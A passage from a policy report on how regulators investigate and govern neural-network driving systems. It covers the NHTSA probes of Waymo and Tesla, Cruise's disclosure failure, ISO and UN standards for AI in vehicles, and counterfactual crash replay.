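| Software | The exact version in each incident, and all related design changes since March 2020 with the reasons for them | Whether an update introduced the fault |
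| Exposure | How many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus | How often the vehicles failed to stop |
| Perception | How Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses | Whether the fault began with detection |
| Permission to proceed | When the ADS or a remote worker may let a vehicle pass a stopped bus | Whether the vehicle followed its design or departed from it |
| Tests | All related tests, simulations and analyses, including drafts | What Waymo knew, and how it tested the repair |

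None of the 12 requests mentions training data or rewards, although a retrained network would presumably count as a design change. An investigator might also want to know how many stopped school buses appeared in the training data, and whether the human drivers in those examples waited.

Waymo's public explanation is fairly brief. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, describes vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. This suggests that the vehicles had often detected a reason to stop and that the fault lay in the decision to leave. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software from the 20 August release up to, but not including, the 5 November release, so an update may have introduced the fault or made it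 worse.

In another incident, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account. The worker's mistake explains much of the incident, but not why the car needed remote assistance or why one wrong answer was enough to make it proceed. Retraining the policy alone might not prevent a similar mistake.

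On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed the original evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo completed the software fix. In the query, NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

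The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the 13 weeks before the fix and 21 in the 26 weeks after it, most would have happened afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen by almost half. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is not public, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures. NHTSA might be able to, since it asked for the number of encounters as well as incidents.

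Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it.

### Recalls without a causal explanation

A company can recall a learned policy without publicly explaining why it failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on Waymo's collisions with gates and chains, attributes them to how the system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". This description covers nearly everything between the sensors and the controls. The report's entry for the cause is "NR", presumably "not reported".

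NHTSA can establish a defect without a causal explanation. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal use could be enough, even if the government had not identified the engineering fault. A regulator can therefore act on a dangerous pattern in a learned policy's driving before anyone understands the network. In a July 2026 letter about driverless vehicles that drive into emergency scenes or block ambulances, NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency" (Holland & Knight, 2026), a term that describes what the vehicles cannot do, regardless of the cause.

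It is harder to judge whether a repair will last when the cause of the problem is unknown. This is easier when engineers wrote the behavior into the software as a rule, as in a 2022 Tesla recall. Tesla had included a "rolling stop" feature that let cars pass some all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and it recalled about 54,000 vehicles to switch the feature off. A network trained on human driving could learn the same habit, because people often roll through stop signs, but it would have no separate feature to switch off.

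In October 2025, NHTSA began examining about 2.9 million Tesla vehicles after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights or entered opposing lanes. Some drivers complained that the car's screen had shown the wrong signal. If so, the system may have misread the light, whereas a correct display would suggest that it read the light correctly but made the wrong decision. In an end-to-end system, however, this evidence is only suggestive, because the display may not reflect what determined the car's path.

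Several of these incidents happened at one junction in Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had acted to address the problem there. A repair at one junction may leave the same weakness at others. By December, the agency had counted at least 80 alleged violations and sent Tesla a detailed information request.

In an earlier case, which began with four crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA asked Tesla in May 2025 how its planned robotaxis would handle sun glare, fog and dust, and what a car would do if visibility worsened during a trip. Tesla answered but asked the agency to keep its answers confidential, so the public could not tell how much Tesla had explained.

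Remedies for driver assistance systems can also target the driver's behavior instead of the driving policy. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles for an update that added warnings and checks meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, its older assistance system. NHTSA opened a recall query four months later, after at least 20 crashes involving vehicles that had received the update.

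### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the car had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with its side. The car therefore tried to pull out of traffic, which can be sensible after a minor side impact. The woman's legs were still in a camera's view, but the system had stopped tracking her as a pedestrian. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software to keep them stationary after such a crash.

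This is a fairly good causal explanation because it identifies an incorrect internal state, connects it to the action and suggests a fix. Investigators could work it out because the system logged readable classifications, much as Uber's system had in Tempe.

Cruise got into trouble with regulators because it had not told them that its car had dragged a pedestrian. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff tried to play the regulators a video, but had connection problems and did not describe the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under its crash-reporting order also left it out.

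California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. The company later paid $112,500 to settle with the state's utilities commission and a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for its incomplete reports. In November 2024, it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. By then, the disclosure failure had harmed the company far more than the fines had, because its robotaxi service had never recovered. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

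Better interpretability would not have prevented Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging. Anyone at the company who had seen the video could have written that the car dragged the woman, even if they knew nothing about its collision classifier. In the school-bus case, by contrast, Waymo acknowledged the behaviour and filed a recall, but the violations continued, so the company may not have understood all of their causes or may have chosen an inadequate remedy. Even when penalties make a company reveal what it knows, it cannot give a causal explanation that it does not have.

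Cruise's omission is also relevant to the dispute over confidential narratives. A company should use the narrative to report what its vehicle did after the first impact. If the public version is blank, witnesses and journalists have no official account to compare with their own evidence.

### Guidance, legislation and California's rules

NHTSA last issued general guidance on automated driving in 2017. On 31 July 2026, it opened a docket, a public file for comments, on replacing that guidance. According to *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency plans to publish draft chapters as they are ready and eventually combine them. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including one on safety cases and one on data monitoring, capture, reporting and governance. Others would cover remote assistance, testing and behaviour after a crash, all of which are relevant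 to the Waymo and Cruise cases. None of the chapter titles mentions machine learning or explanation.

The chapter on data could recommend that developers keep the network fingerprint and sensor input discussed in section 4. But the guidance will be voluntary, so the companies with the weakest records could ignore it. NHTSA (2024) had earlier proposed a programme that was also voluntary, but applicants would have undergone independent assessments of their safety processes.

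NHTSA has more influence when a company needs an exemption from existing vehicle standards, for example to sell a car without a steering wheel. The agency can then set conditions before the vehicles enter service and revise those conditions as the software changes. *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* suggests that applicants describe their safety case, performance thresholds, testing methods and any conditions in which the automated driving system may break traffic laws. This information is optional, but NHTSA can reject a poorly supported application. Most such exemptions cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year, and a robotaxi with ordinary controls may not need one.

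In March 2026, NHTSA also began work on binding performance requirements for ADS. A federal standard must by law be practicable and objective, so it would probably test the vehicle's behavior without requiring the manufacturer to explain its network.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for an ADS. If the bill does not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. If it passes, its value will depend on whether NHTSA has the staff and authority to challenge weak safety cases.

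California requires permits for driverless vehicles and collects its own reports. Permit holders have long had to report collisions within ten days. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has also moved to replace annual counts of "disengagements", when the ADS stops driving or a person takes over, with data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Since July 2026, police who see a driverless vehicle break a traffic law, such as by passing a stopped school bus, have been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance, even if there was no collision. The company must send the notice to the department within 72 hours.

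## Standards and proposed rules for trained components

The regulations described so far say little about how a company should train or test a neural network. Carmakers take much of that detail from voluntary engineering standards, including four from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that are relevant to learned driving policies. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers harm that a system can cause without a fault. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI, and ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving as a whole.

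Governments are also debating whether binding rules should go further. They could regulate the company's processes, the vehicle's behaviour or the developer's ability to explain that behaviour.

### Faults, and harm without a fault

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor, a corrupted memory cell or a programming error. For each hazard, engineers rate how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a person could keep control. The ratings determine how strict the later requirements are. Failing to brake for a pedestrian would rate highly in a robotaxi, because there is no driver to step in. The engineers then write safety requirements, trace each one through the design to the code, and test it. The required documents and results, which ISO calls work products, include the hazard analysis, the requirements, the test reports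 and a safety case.

The part on software assumes that people write code to meet a specification. One of its checks measures how much of the code the tests have run. In a handwritten program, this can expose a gap in the tests, since a branch the tests never ran might hold the rule for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A neural network performs largely the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one test image can run nearly all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it will respond to the next image.

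ISO 26262 is still useful for the computer that runs the network, since a memory fault that alters a parameter is an ordinary malfunction. It does not cover the blind spot for dark coats described in section 1, because every component in that case works as designed.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, was written for such cases. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which NHTSA also used in its July 2026 letter about driverless vehicles at emergency scenes. A triggering condition turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. In the hypothetical crash, the insufficiency might be a weak response to low contrast, and the trigger a dark coat in front of a van at dusk. Engineers look for such pairs, test them, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the system after release. They also search for hazardous situations not yet identified. They can do much of this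 by observing which conditions lead to which behaviour, without finding out what happens inside the network.

### The two newer specifications

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard needs. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on either the process or the product. The document sets out principles for building an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI components of one vehicle. Nine clauses end with lists of work products, on subjects from safety requirements and datasets to testing, software tools and operation.

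ISO says the document covers the principles of machine learning but not the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. Its detailed guidance on deriving requirements is for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. That guidance suits imitation learning, but it fits less well when a policy has also learned from rewards in simulation.

The specification takes most of its AI vocabulary from another ISO standard, which defines explainability as the ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way that people can understand. A fluent explanation that named the wrong factors would not meet this definition, but the definition gives assessors no method for detecting the error. According to the contents of ISO's final draft, the nearest things to explanation techniques are in Annex G. They include saliency maps, which highlight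 the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and interpretable latent features, which are internal signals whose meaning people can read. Annex G is informative, meaning that it offers guidance, so a company can conform to the specification without using either technique.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) replaced a 2020 technical report. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems and sets requirements and recommendations for the whole safety case, including the level of risk the company will accept. An informative annex applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. According to ISO, the specification exempts any automated driving system that was already in operation or under development when it was published, so a company with robotaxis on the road in April 2025 could consider its system exempt.

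| | Subject | Status | Main work products | Closest it comes to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | Standard, 2018 edition | Hazard analysis, safety requirements, test reports, safety case | Tracing each requirement to the code |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a fault | Standard, 2022 | Analysis of insufficiencies and triggers, test results, argument for release | Naming the conditions that trigger a failure |
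| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Specification, December 2024; marked for revision in February 2026 | AI safety requirements, dataset records, test results, assurance argument | Saliency maps and readable features, as optional measures |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Level 3 and 4 driving systems | Specification, April 2025; marked for revision in December 2025 | Risk acceptance criteria, validation results, safety case | An informative annex on AI |

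ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision eight months after publishing it, and ISO/PAS 8800 fourteen months after publishing it. A company that bases its safety case on either document may soon have to update the safety case.

### How regulators use voluntary standards

All four documents are voluntary, and ISO cannot enforce them. The Estonian standards catalogue lists no directive or regulation connected with ISO/TS 5083. But a regulator can give a standard legal force by referring to it, and ISO asked reviewers to consider that possibility on the cover of its final draft of ISO/PAS 8800.

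The European Union already applies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 indirectly. Its regulation on fully automated vehicles requires auditors to be competent in both standards, so a manufacturer that ignored them would face an auditor trained to look for the documents they require. Because the regulation dates from 2022, before either of the newer specifications, an auditor can meet the requirement without having read ISO's guidance on AI.

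Standards may also influence court cases. If the injured pedestrian's lawyer showed that ISO had published advice on testing datasets two years before the car went on sale, the company would find it harder to argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness. The lawyer would have to buy that advice, because ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for ISO/PAS 8800. The price is trivial for a carmaker, but it is awkward to charge for a document that might determine what the public can expect.

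### One requirement from data to road

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves much for the company to decide, as the example below shows by following one requirement through it. The stages come from the specification, and all the figures are invented.

A robotaxi must detect pedestrians at night. In the hypothetical crash, the car had 0.8 seconds to start braking. The company takes that as its limit and allows 0.5 seconds for detection and 0.3 for everything else. At ten images per second, the network has five images in which to detect the pedestrian.

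The company now has to choose a measurement. Suppose that the network misses 20% of pedestrians in single images at night. If the misses were independent, it would miss someone five times in a row with probability

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about once in 3,000 pedestrians. But they are not independent, because a coat that blends into a van in one image usually blends into it in the next four. A requirement based on single images would therefore seriously understate the danger. The company should measure how often the network misses a person for the whole half second.

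*Data specification.* The dataset must include pedestrians in every relevant condition. The company lists four levels of light, three shades of clothing, three distances, three degrees of concealment, and adults and children, which makes 216 combinations. It wants 500 examples of each, or 108,000. Ordinary driving supplies the common combinations quickly. If one pedestrian in 20,000 is a partly hidden child in dark clothes on an unlit street, the company would have to record 10 million pedestrians to collect 500 of them. It will probably stage some scenes and simulate others.

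The ITF gives a reason to include age by citing a 2024 comparison of eight pedestrian detectors, which missed a 20% higher share of children than of adults. In some conditions, including differences in light and contrast, the detectors also missed people with dark skin 4% to 8% more often. Privacy measures can introduce further errors. A participant in the ITF's discussions reported that a system became biased when it processed images with faces and licence plates removed.

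ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for a safety analysis of the dataset. A careful analyst would check how the pedestrians were labelled. If people labelled them from camera images, they probably missed some in dark coats. The network would then learn to treat those parts of the image as empty, and if the test set had the same mistakes, the network's errors would be counted as correct. The company can guard against this by labelling from lidar or a thermal camera, neither of which depends on the colour of a coat in the way an ordinary camera does.

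*Training.* Rare cases contribute little to the loss that training reduces. If one recorded moment in 5,000 shows a person in a dark coat at dusk, and errors are of similar size across all moments, these moments contribute 0.02% of the loss. Counting each of them 50 times raises their share to about 1%. The company would record this weighting. It would also record the versions of its training software, because a bug in a software library can change the resulting network.

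The test in section 2 included only 60 encounters with people in dark coats. To show with the same confidence as before that the failure rate for this group is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 such encounters without a failure. If people in dark coats at dusk make up 2% of encounters on public roads, the company would need about 150,000 encounters there to collect that many, so most of the evidence will have to come from tracks and simulation.

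A purely end-to-end system also causes trouble at this stage. It may have no output that represents a detected pedestrian, in which case nobody can test the half-second requirement directly. An added readable output would have the weakness described in section 4, so the company may prefer to rewrite the requirement as "begins to brake within 0.8 seconds", which anyone can measure. Passing this version is better evidence of safety, but a failed test no longer shows whether the network missed the pedestrian or misjudged what she would do.

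Suppose the improved policy still brakes late for 1 in 500 people in dark coats at dusk. The company estimates its vehicles meet one such person in their path every 10,000 km. A fleet that drives 10 million km a year would have 1,000 of these encounters and brake late in two of them. The company has to either argue that this residual risk is acceptable, for instance by comparing it with human drivers in the same conditions, or reduce it further by having its vehicles slow down beside parked vans after sunset.

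The result depends heavily on the estimate of one encounter per 10,000 km. The example argument in ISO's final draft includes "assurance claim points", where the company justifies its confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. Here the company might have to disclose that it based the estimate on coats counted in July. If the true winter figure is one per 2,000 km, the fleet would brake late at a rate of ten times a year.

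*Field monitoring.* After a year, the company finds seven cases of late braking when it expected two. If the expectation were right, the probability of seven or more would be

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{6} \frac{e^{-2}\,2^k}{k!} \approx 0.0045$$

or about 1 in 220, so something in the argument is almost certainly wrong. To count these cases at all, the company has to find pedestrians that its cars missed, perhaps by running a slower and more accurate network over random recordings. It can then restrict the cars' speed at dusk while it retrains the policy and repeats the tests.

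A company could complete every stage without finding out why its network brakes late, and so choose the wrong fix. For example, adding training images of people in dark coats may change little if the network already detects these people but predicts that they will wait.

### The UN working group on AI

WP.29, the UN body that adopted the new driving regulations, has had AI on its agenda for several years. Its working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, produced a draft resolution in 2023, and delegates then disagreed about its status. The carmakers' association OICA wanted WP.29 to endorse it as a foundation for later guidance. Canada and the European Commission considered that unnecessary for a text that would keep changing. The draft became a "guidance document", and WP.29 finally adopted it in June 2024 as UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*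 (2024). (UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, hosts WP.29.)

The paper contains definitions, uses of AI and a few recommendations. It recommends that developers validate AI systems before deployment and that updates not "significantly modify" a certified function unless certification resumes. The recommendation doesn't specify how much change is significant, which is the difficult question for a retrained network.

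In March 2025, Britain, also speaking for Germany, proposed a working group on AI. Manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions. According to UNECE's *AI* (2025), the authorities that approve vehicles and the technical services that test vehicles for them "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop such systems. Yet by then the European Union had for more than two years required authorities to assess fully automated vehicles.

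Britain proposed guidance on best practice. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the group's later terms of reference call for a "reference document" with guiding questions and answers. The European Union insisted that the work should not prejudge whether countries need binding requirements. In March 2026 Sweden accepted revised terms for the group but pointed out that someone would eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess AI.

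By April, the group had a catalogue of 23 risks, arranged by stage of development. They include black-box behaviour, insufficient test coverage and distribution shift, which occurs when road conditions differ from those in the training data. For each risk, the catalogue lists relevant parts of ISO/PAS 8800, the EU's AI Act and other frameworks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain wanted to add organisational risks, such as having the same people develop and verify a system. The carmakers' and suppliers' associations offered a list of 14 risks.

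UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, submitted in June 2026, combines much of this material. It identifies seven risks that are present throughout a system's life, including poor documentation and "process drift", in which a company gradually stops following its own procedures. It illustrates how companies manage these risks, drawing on ISO standards and the UN regulations for cybersecurity and software updates.

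This could give an auditor useful questions to ask. For example, an auditor concerned about distribution shift could ask how the company compares its training data with recent recordings. The draft is less useful for black-box behaviour if it refers the auditor to ISO/PAS 8800, where the explanation techniques are optional.

The draft was unfinished, and WP.29 gave the group another year. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July proposal to reorganise the text, would move the table of risks and practices to an annex and discuss general themes in the main body. Drafting instructions summarised by GlobalAutoRegs call for "conceptual language" and no prescriptive guidance. That may help countries with different approval systems agree, but the authorities originally needed to know what evidence to ask for and how to judge it, so the annex could turn out to be the most useful part.

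A formal version is due in June 2027, several months after Regulation No. 185 is expected to take effect. Authorities may get some help earlier from a separate workshop on applying the new driving rules. Canada, France and Japan chair the workshop, which first met on 15 October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the workshop's aims include exchanging interpretations and good practice.

### When a retrained network counts as new

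The UN working document mentioned in section 1, which is not binding, treats every retrained network as a new version of the system. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the manufacturer would have to verify and validate the system again, have it reassessed, and release it through a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156. The summary does not specify whether the manufacturer or the authority carries out the reassessment.

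Such a rule makes technical sense because retraining can alter every parameter in a network, including those that affect situations the engineers never meant to change. When engineers change one function in a handwritten program, by contrast, they can often limit their tests to the parts that depend on it. Suppose the old version of a network fails 20 of 10,000 test scenarios and the new one fails 15. If the old version passed eight of those 15, the update has introduced eight weaknesses that the totals alone would not show.

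Having an authority fully reassess every update would be slow. A developer that releases a version every two weeks would need 26 assessments a year for each type of vehicle, and safety fixes might have to wait behind minor improvements, such as smoother lane changes. A reasonable compromise would let the manufacturer reassess routine updates under audited procedures, and require the authority's approval when the operational design domain (ODD), the architecture or the results of critical scenarios change. The authority should still see the scenario-by-scenario comparison for routine updates, because the manufacturer decides which updates count as routine.

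### Japan's paper and the Dutch alternative

Japan's October 2026 paper is the most direct attempt to put end-to-end systems on the UN's agenda. It says these systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less, because they depend less on high-definition maps. It also raises the three concerns listed in section 4, about visibility, reproducibility and root causes.

The paper does not propose any requirements yet. Under its three-step plan, governments and industry would identify the main issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then draft amendments. In a later update, Japan reported on the responses to the first step, which covered explainability, safety in unknown scenarios, training data and retraining, and whether existing rules apply. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan found little support for treating end-to-end systems as a special case and now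 proposes to move to the second step. The subject is on the agenda for the drafting group's meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December.

The first paper left room for requirements that apply only to end-to-end systems, while the update treats explainability more generally, as a basis for finding causes and making repairs. This change is sensible because companies use "end-to-end" loosely, as Section 1 showed, and a rule that depended on the term would encourage them to describe their systems differently.

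On 22 October the Netherlands presented the AI working group with another approach, which would require manufacturers to have an AI management system. This would be in addition to the systems they already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Manufacturers would have to control how they collect data, develop and test models, approve changes and monitor vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands argued that regulating these processes would avoid the need for special AI test procedures and for a new approval with each model update.

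The proposal aligns with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI. NEN's *Information technology* (2026), the Dutch standards body's edition of ISO/IEC 42001, describes requirements for setting up and continually improving an organisation's AI management system. Because a bank could meet these requirements as easily as a carmaker, a certificate would show that a company manages AI in an orderly way but would provide little evidence that its cars stop for pedestrians.

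The Dutch approach also overlaps with the SMS audit that Regulation No. 185 already requires. A second management system is useful mainly if its auditors ask questions about data and training that a general safety auditor would overlook. Otherwise, the company could show both sets of auditors much the same procedures.

### The International Transport Forum's recommendations

The ITF's 2025 report recommends that regulators use all three approaches. Besides the explainable design mentioned in section 1, it recommends that companies collect and handle training data in ways outsiders can verify, and that they keep metadata (records of where the data came from and what they contain). It also recommends that companies report incidents, and possibly near misses, together with the distance driven.

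The ITF recommends testing with scenarios that authorities continually update and randomise. If manufacturers know the scenarios in advance, they can optimise for them and leave the vehicle less safe in other situations. The risk is greater for a learned policy, because a company can add a thousand copies of the official test to the training data without anyone intending to cheat. Safety Pool, a British database, has collected about 250,000 scenarios by rewarding useful contributions with credits that companies use to access the rest. A UN task force on exchanging scenario information is due to start work on 17 December 2026.

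The report is most ambitious on explanation. Participants in its discussions wanted the industry to move towards models that are explainable by design, rather than try to explain black boxes afterwards. The report reproduces an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which nearly the same part of an image appeared to support two entirely different conclusions, so knowing which part the network used did not explain its decision.

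The ITF has weaker evidence that developers can follow this advice. Its report includes the view that explainability and accuracy do not necessarily conflict, but also a warning that requiring explainability could reduce performance. The discussions also took place in January 2023, before Tesla released its end-to-end version 12 and several other developers adopted similar designs. Those choices suggest that the companies saw an advantage in giving up readable parts, though they may have been wrong. A regulator that required explainable design would need evidence from current driving systems that the requirement would not reduce safety much.

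According to the report, most of the skills needed to enforce its recommendations are in private companies, and building them in public authorities is a challenge.

### Three kinds of rule applied to one fault

We can compare the proposals using the robotaxi from section 2, whose policy fails to yield to 1 in 50 people in dark coats at dusk.

Under process rules, an auditor examines how the company chose its data and tests. If the data specification lists clothing, the company will probably find a fault involving clothing before any car reaches the road, and the same procedure will protect later versions. But if nobody thought to include clothing, the company can follow its procedures and still sell a car with the fault. An auditor with expertise in machine learning might notice the omission, but the EU regulation does not require that expertise.

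Performance rules require the vehicle to behave safely, whatever technology it contains. China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, published in July 2026, includes such rules, for example on where a vehicle should stop after a failure. A UN group is also preparing night-time pedestrian tests for automatic emergency braking, which are planned to take effect in September 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group still has to settle the lighting and the pedestrian dummy, and those details would determine whether the tests reveal poor detection of pedestrians in dark clothing.

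Even a well-chosen test can miss an intermittent fault. If a vehicle failed in 2% of runs with a dummy in a dark coat at dusk, ten runs of that scenario would have only about an 18% chance of producing at least one failure. Random tests that varied four levels of light and four shades of clothing would use that combination one time in 16, so about one test in 800 would fail. A hundred such tests on a track would have a 12% chance of producing a failure. Running 3,000 in simulation would raise the chance to 98%, provided that the simulator reproduced the fault. Testers would expect about four failures, all at dusk with dark coats, a pattern people would notice. However, the tests can vary only the features someone has listed.

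A duty to explain could help with features that nobody has listed. If engineers could show that the policy relies strongly on the contrast between a person and the background, they would know to test it on pedestrians in dark coats without waiting for a crash. This is the best argument for requiring causal explanations before sale. The argument depends on techniques that identify what really influences a decision. Without them, the company could submit a convincing but mistaken account, and the authority would have no way to reject it.

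Supporters of technology-neutral rules argue that regulators should not penalise a design that drives well for being hard to interpret. This is largely right for approval before sale, because pedestrians need the car to stop and do not benefit directly from an interpretable network. The argument is less persuasive after a failure. Waymo's school-bus violations continued after its software fix, and a regulator then needs to know whether the next repair addresses the cause.

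A requirement to "determine the root cause" is worded neutrally but can affect manufacturers unequally. A company with a modular system may be able to find the cause in its logs, while one with an end-to-end network may need weeks of experiments. That difference is fair because each company chose its design, so long as the requirement is possible to meet.

A narrower duty that applies only after a serious failure would be easier to defend than a general requirement for explainable AI. The developer would have to show by experiment that changing the suspected cause changes the behaviour, and that the repaired system passes tests on variations of the same situation. Any design could in principle meet this requirement, and an authority could check the results without understanding every part of the network. But the developer would first have to reproduce the failure, which Japan expects to be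 difficult with end-to-end systems.

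## Replaying a crash with one thing changed

To meet the narrow duty proposed at the end of section 6, a developer would need a way to experiment on a crash that has already happened. Engineers can rerun the crash in simulation, since they cannot restage it on a public street. They load the recorded scene, let the same version of the policy drive through it, change one factor and see whether the crash still happens. Researchers call this counterfactual replay.

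### The procedure

1. Rebuild the scene from recordings, maps and physical evidence, starting several seconds before the crash.
2. Load the exact version of the model that was driving, with any memory it carried forward from earlier seconds.
3. Run the scene unchanged several times, and check that the car behaves as it did on the road. If it does not, something is missing from the simulation, and the remaining steps cannot explain the crash.
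4. Choose one factor, such as the car's speed or the colour of a coat, and decide what to replace it with.
5. Run the scene again the same number of times, with only that factor changed.
6. Compare how often the crash happens in the two sets of runs.

A factor is necessary for the crash if the crash happens when the factor is present but not when engineers change that factor alone. If results vary between runs, they can instead check whether the change makes the crash much rarer.

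This "but-for" test fails when two causes are each sufficient. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a match. Either match would have started the fire, so neither is necessary. Similarly, sun glare and a dark coat might each be enough to delay braking, so removing only one would not prevent the delay.

The remedy is to change factors in combination, but ten factors have 1,023 possible combinations. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a shortcut for simulated crashes that involve obstacles. An algorithm removes obstacles in order of their estimated contribution until the crash no longer happens. From the removed obstacles, it then discards any whose removal made no difference, which leaves a minimal set.

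### A worked example

Suppose a car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second (about 48 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in the road. The brakes take hold 0.5 seconds after the policy responds, and then slow the car at 7 metres per second squared. To stop, the car needs

$$13.4 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 19.5 \text{ m}$$

In the crash, the policy first responded when the pedestrian was 18 metres away. The car covered 6.7 metres before the brakes took hold, which left 11.3 metres for braking, so it hit her at

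$$\sqrt{13.4^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 11.3} \approx 4.6 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 17 km/h. Engineers rerun the scene and make the car respond at 25 metres. It stops with about 5.5 metres to spare, so the late response was necessary for the crash.

Changing other factors would also have prevented the crash. With the policy still responding at 18 metres, the car would have stopped in time if the brakes had taken hold after 0.3 seconds, or if it had been travelling at 12 metres per second. People still have to decide which change the developer should have made. A change can also be too small to prevent the crash. If the policy had responded at 19 metres, the car would still have hit her, at about 2.7 metres per second.

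None of these runs shows why the policy responded late, because the engineers imposed the earlier response. To investigate why, they have to change the network's input and let it respond by itself. For the crash in section 1, they could give the pedestrian a light coat. If the car then braked in time, the dark coat was necessary for the late response, and the engineers would have less reason to suspect that the network had learned to keep its speed on streets like that one. If the car still braked late, they could try the same pedestrian on a different street.

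### Open loop and closed loop

In the simplest kind of replay, called open-loop, engineers feed the recording to the network and note what it plans at each moment. The plan does not affect the next image, so even if the network now plans to brake at 25 metres, the recording still shows the view from a car that kept going. An open-loop replay can therefore show when the policy first responds, but not whether the car would have hit anyone.

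In a closed-loop simulation, the car moves as the network directs, and the simulator generates new sensor input from the car's new position. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes how AlpaSim, a simulator built from real driving logs, does this at every step. In a full simulation, other road users also react to the car, but many tests described as closed-loop leave this out. For example, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in the AlpaSim challenge that *Lao Siji* (2026) entered and in *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark of 800 real scenarios from 15 urban intersections.

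*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four end-to-end policies in reconstructed scenes, once with recorded traffic and once with traffic that reacts. With recorded traffic, 195 of 656 runs ended in a collision that was not the policy's fault, nearly always because another vehicle rear-ended the car. With reactive traffic, 9 did. Collisions that were the policy's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance.

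If engineers replay a crash with the car braking earlier, a vehicle behind it that repeats its recorded motion may drive into it. An investigator could easily conclude, wrongly, that braking earlier would only have caused a different crash.

### Waymo's reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo was already using this kind of replay in 2020. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that when a test operator took over from the software, the company simulated what the car would have done otherwise. The simulation used the recorded sensor data and the software version running at the time. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user, Waymo also simulated that person's behaviour.

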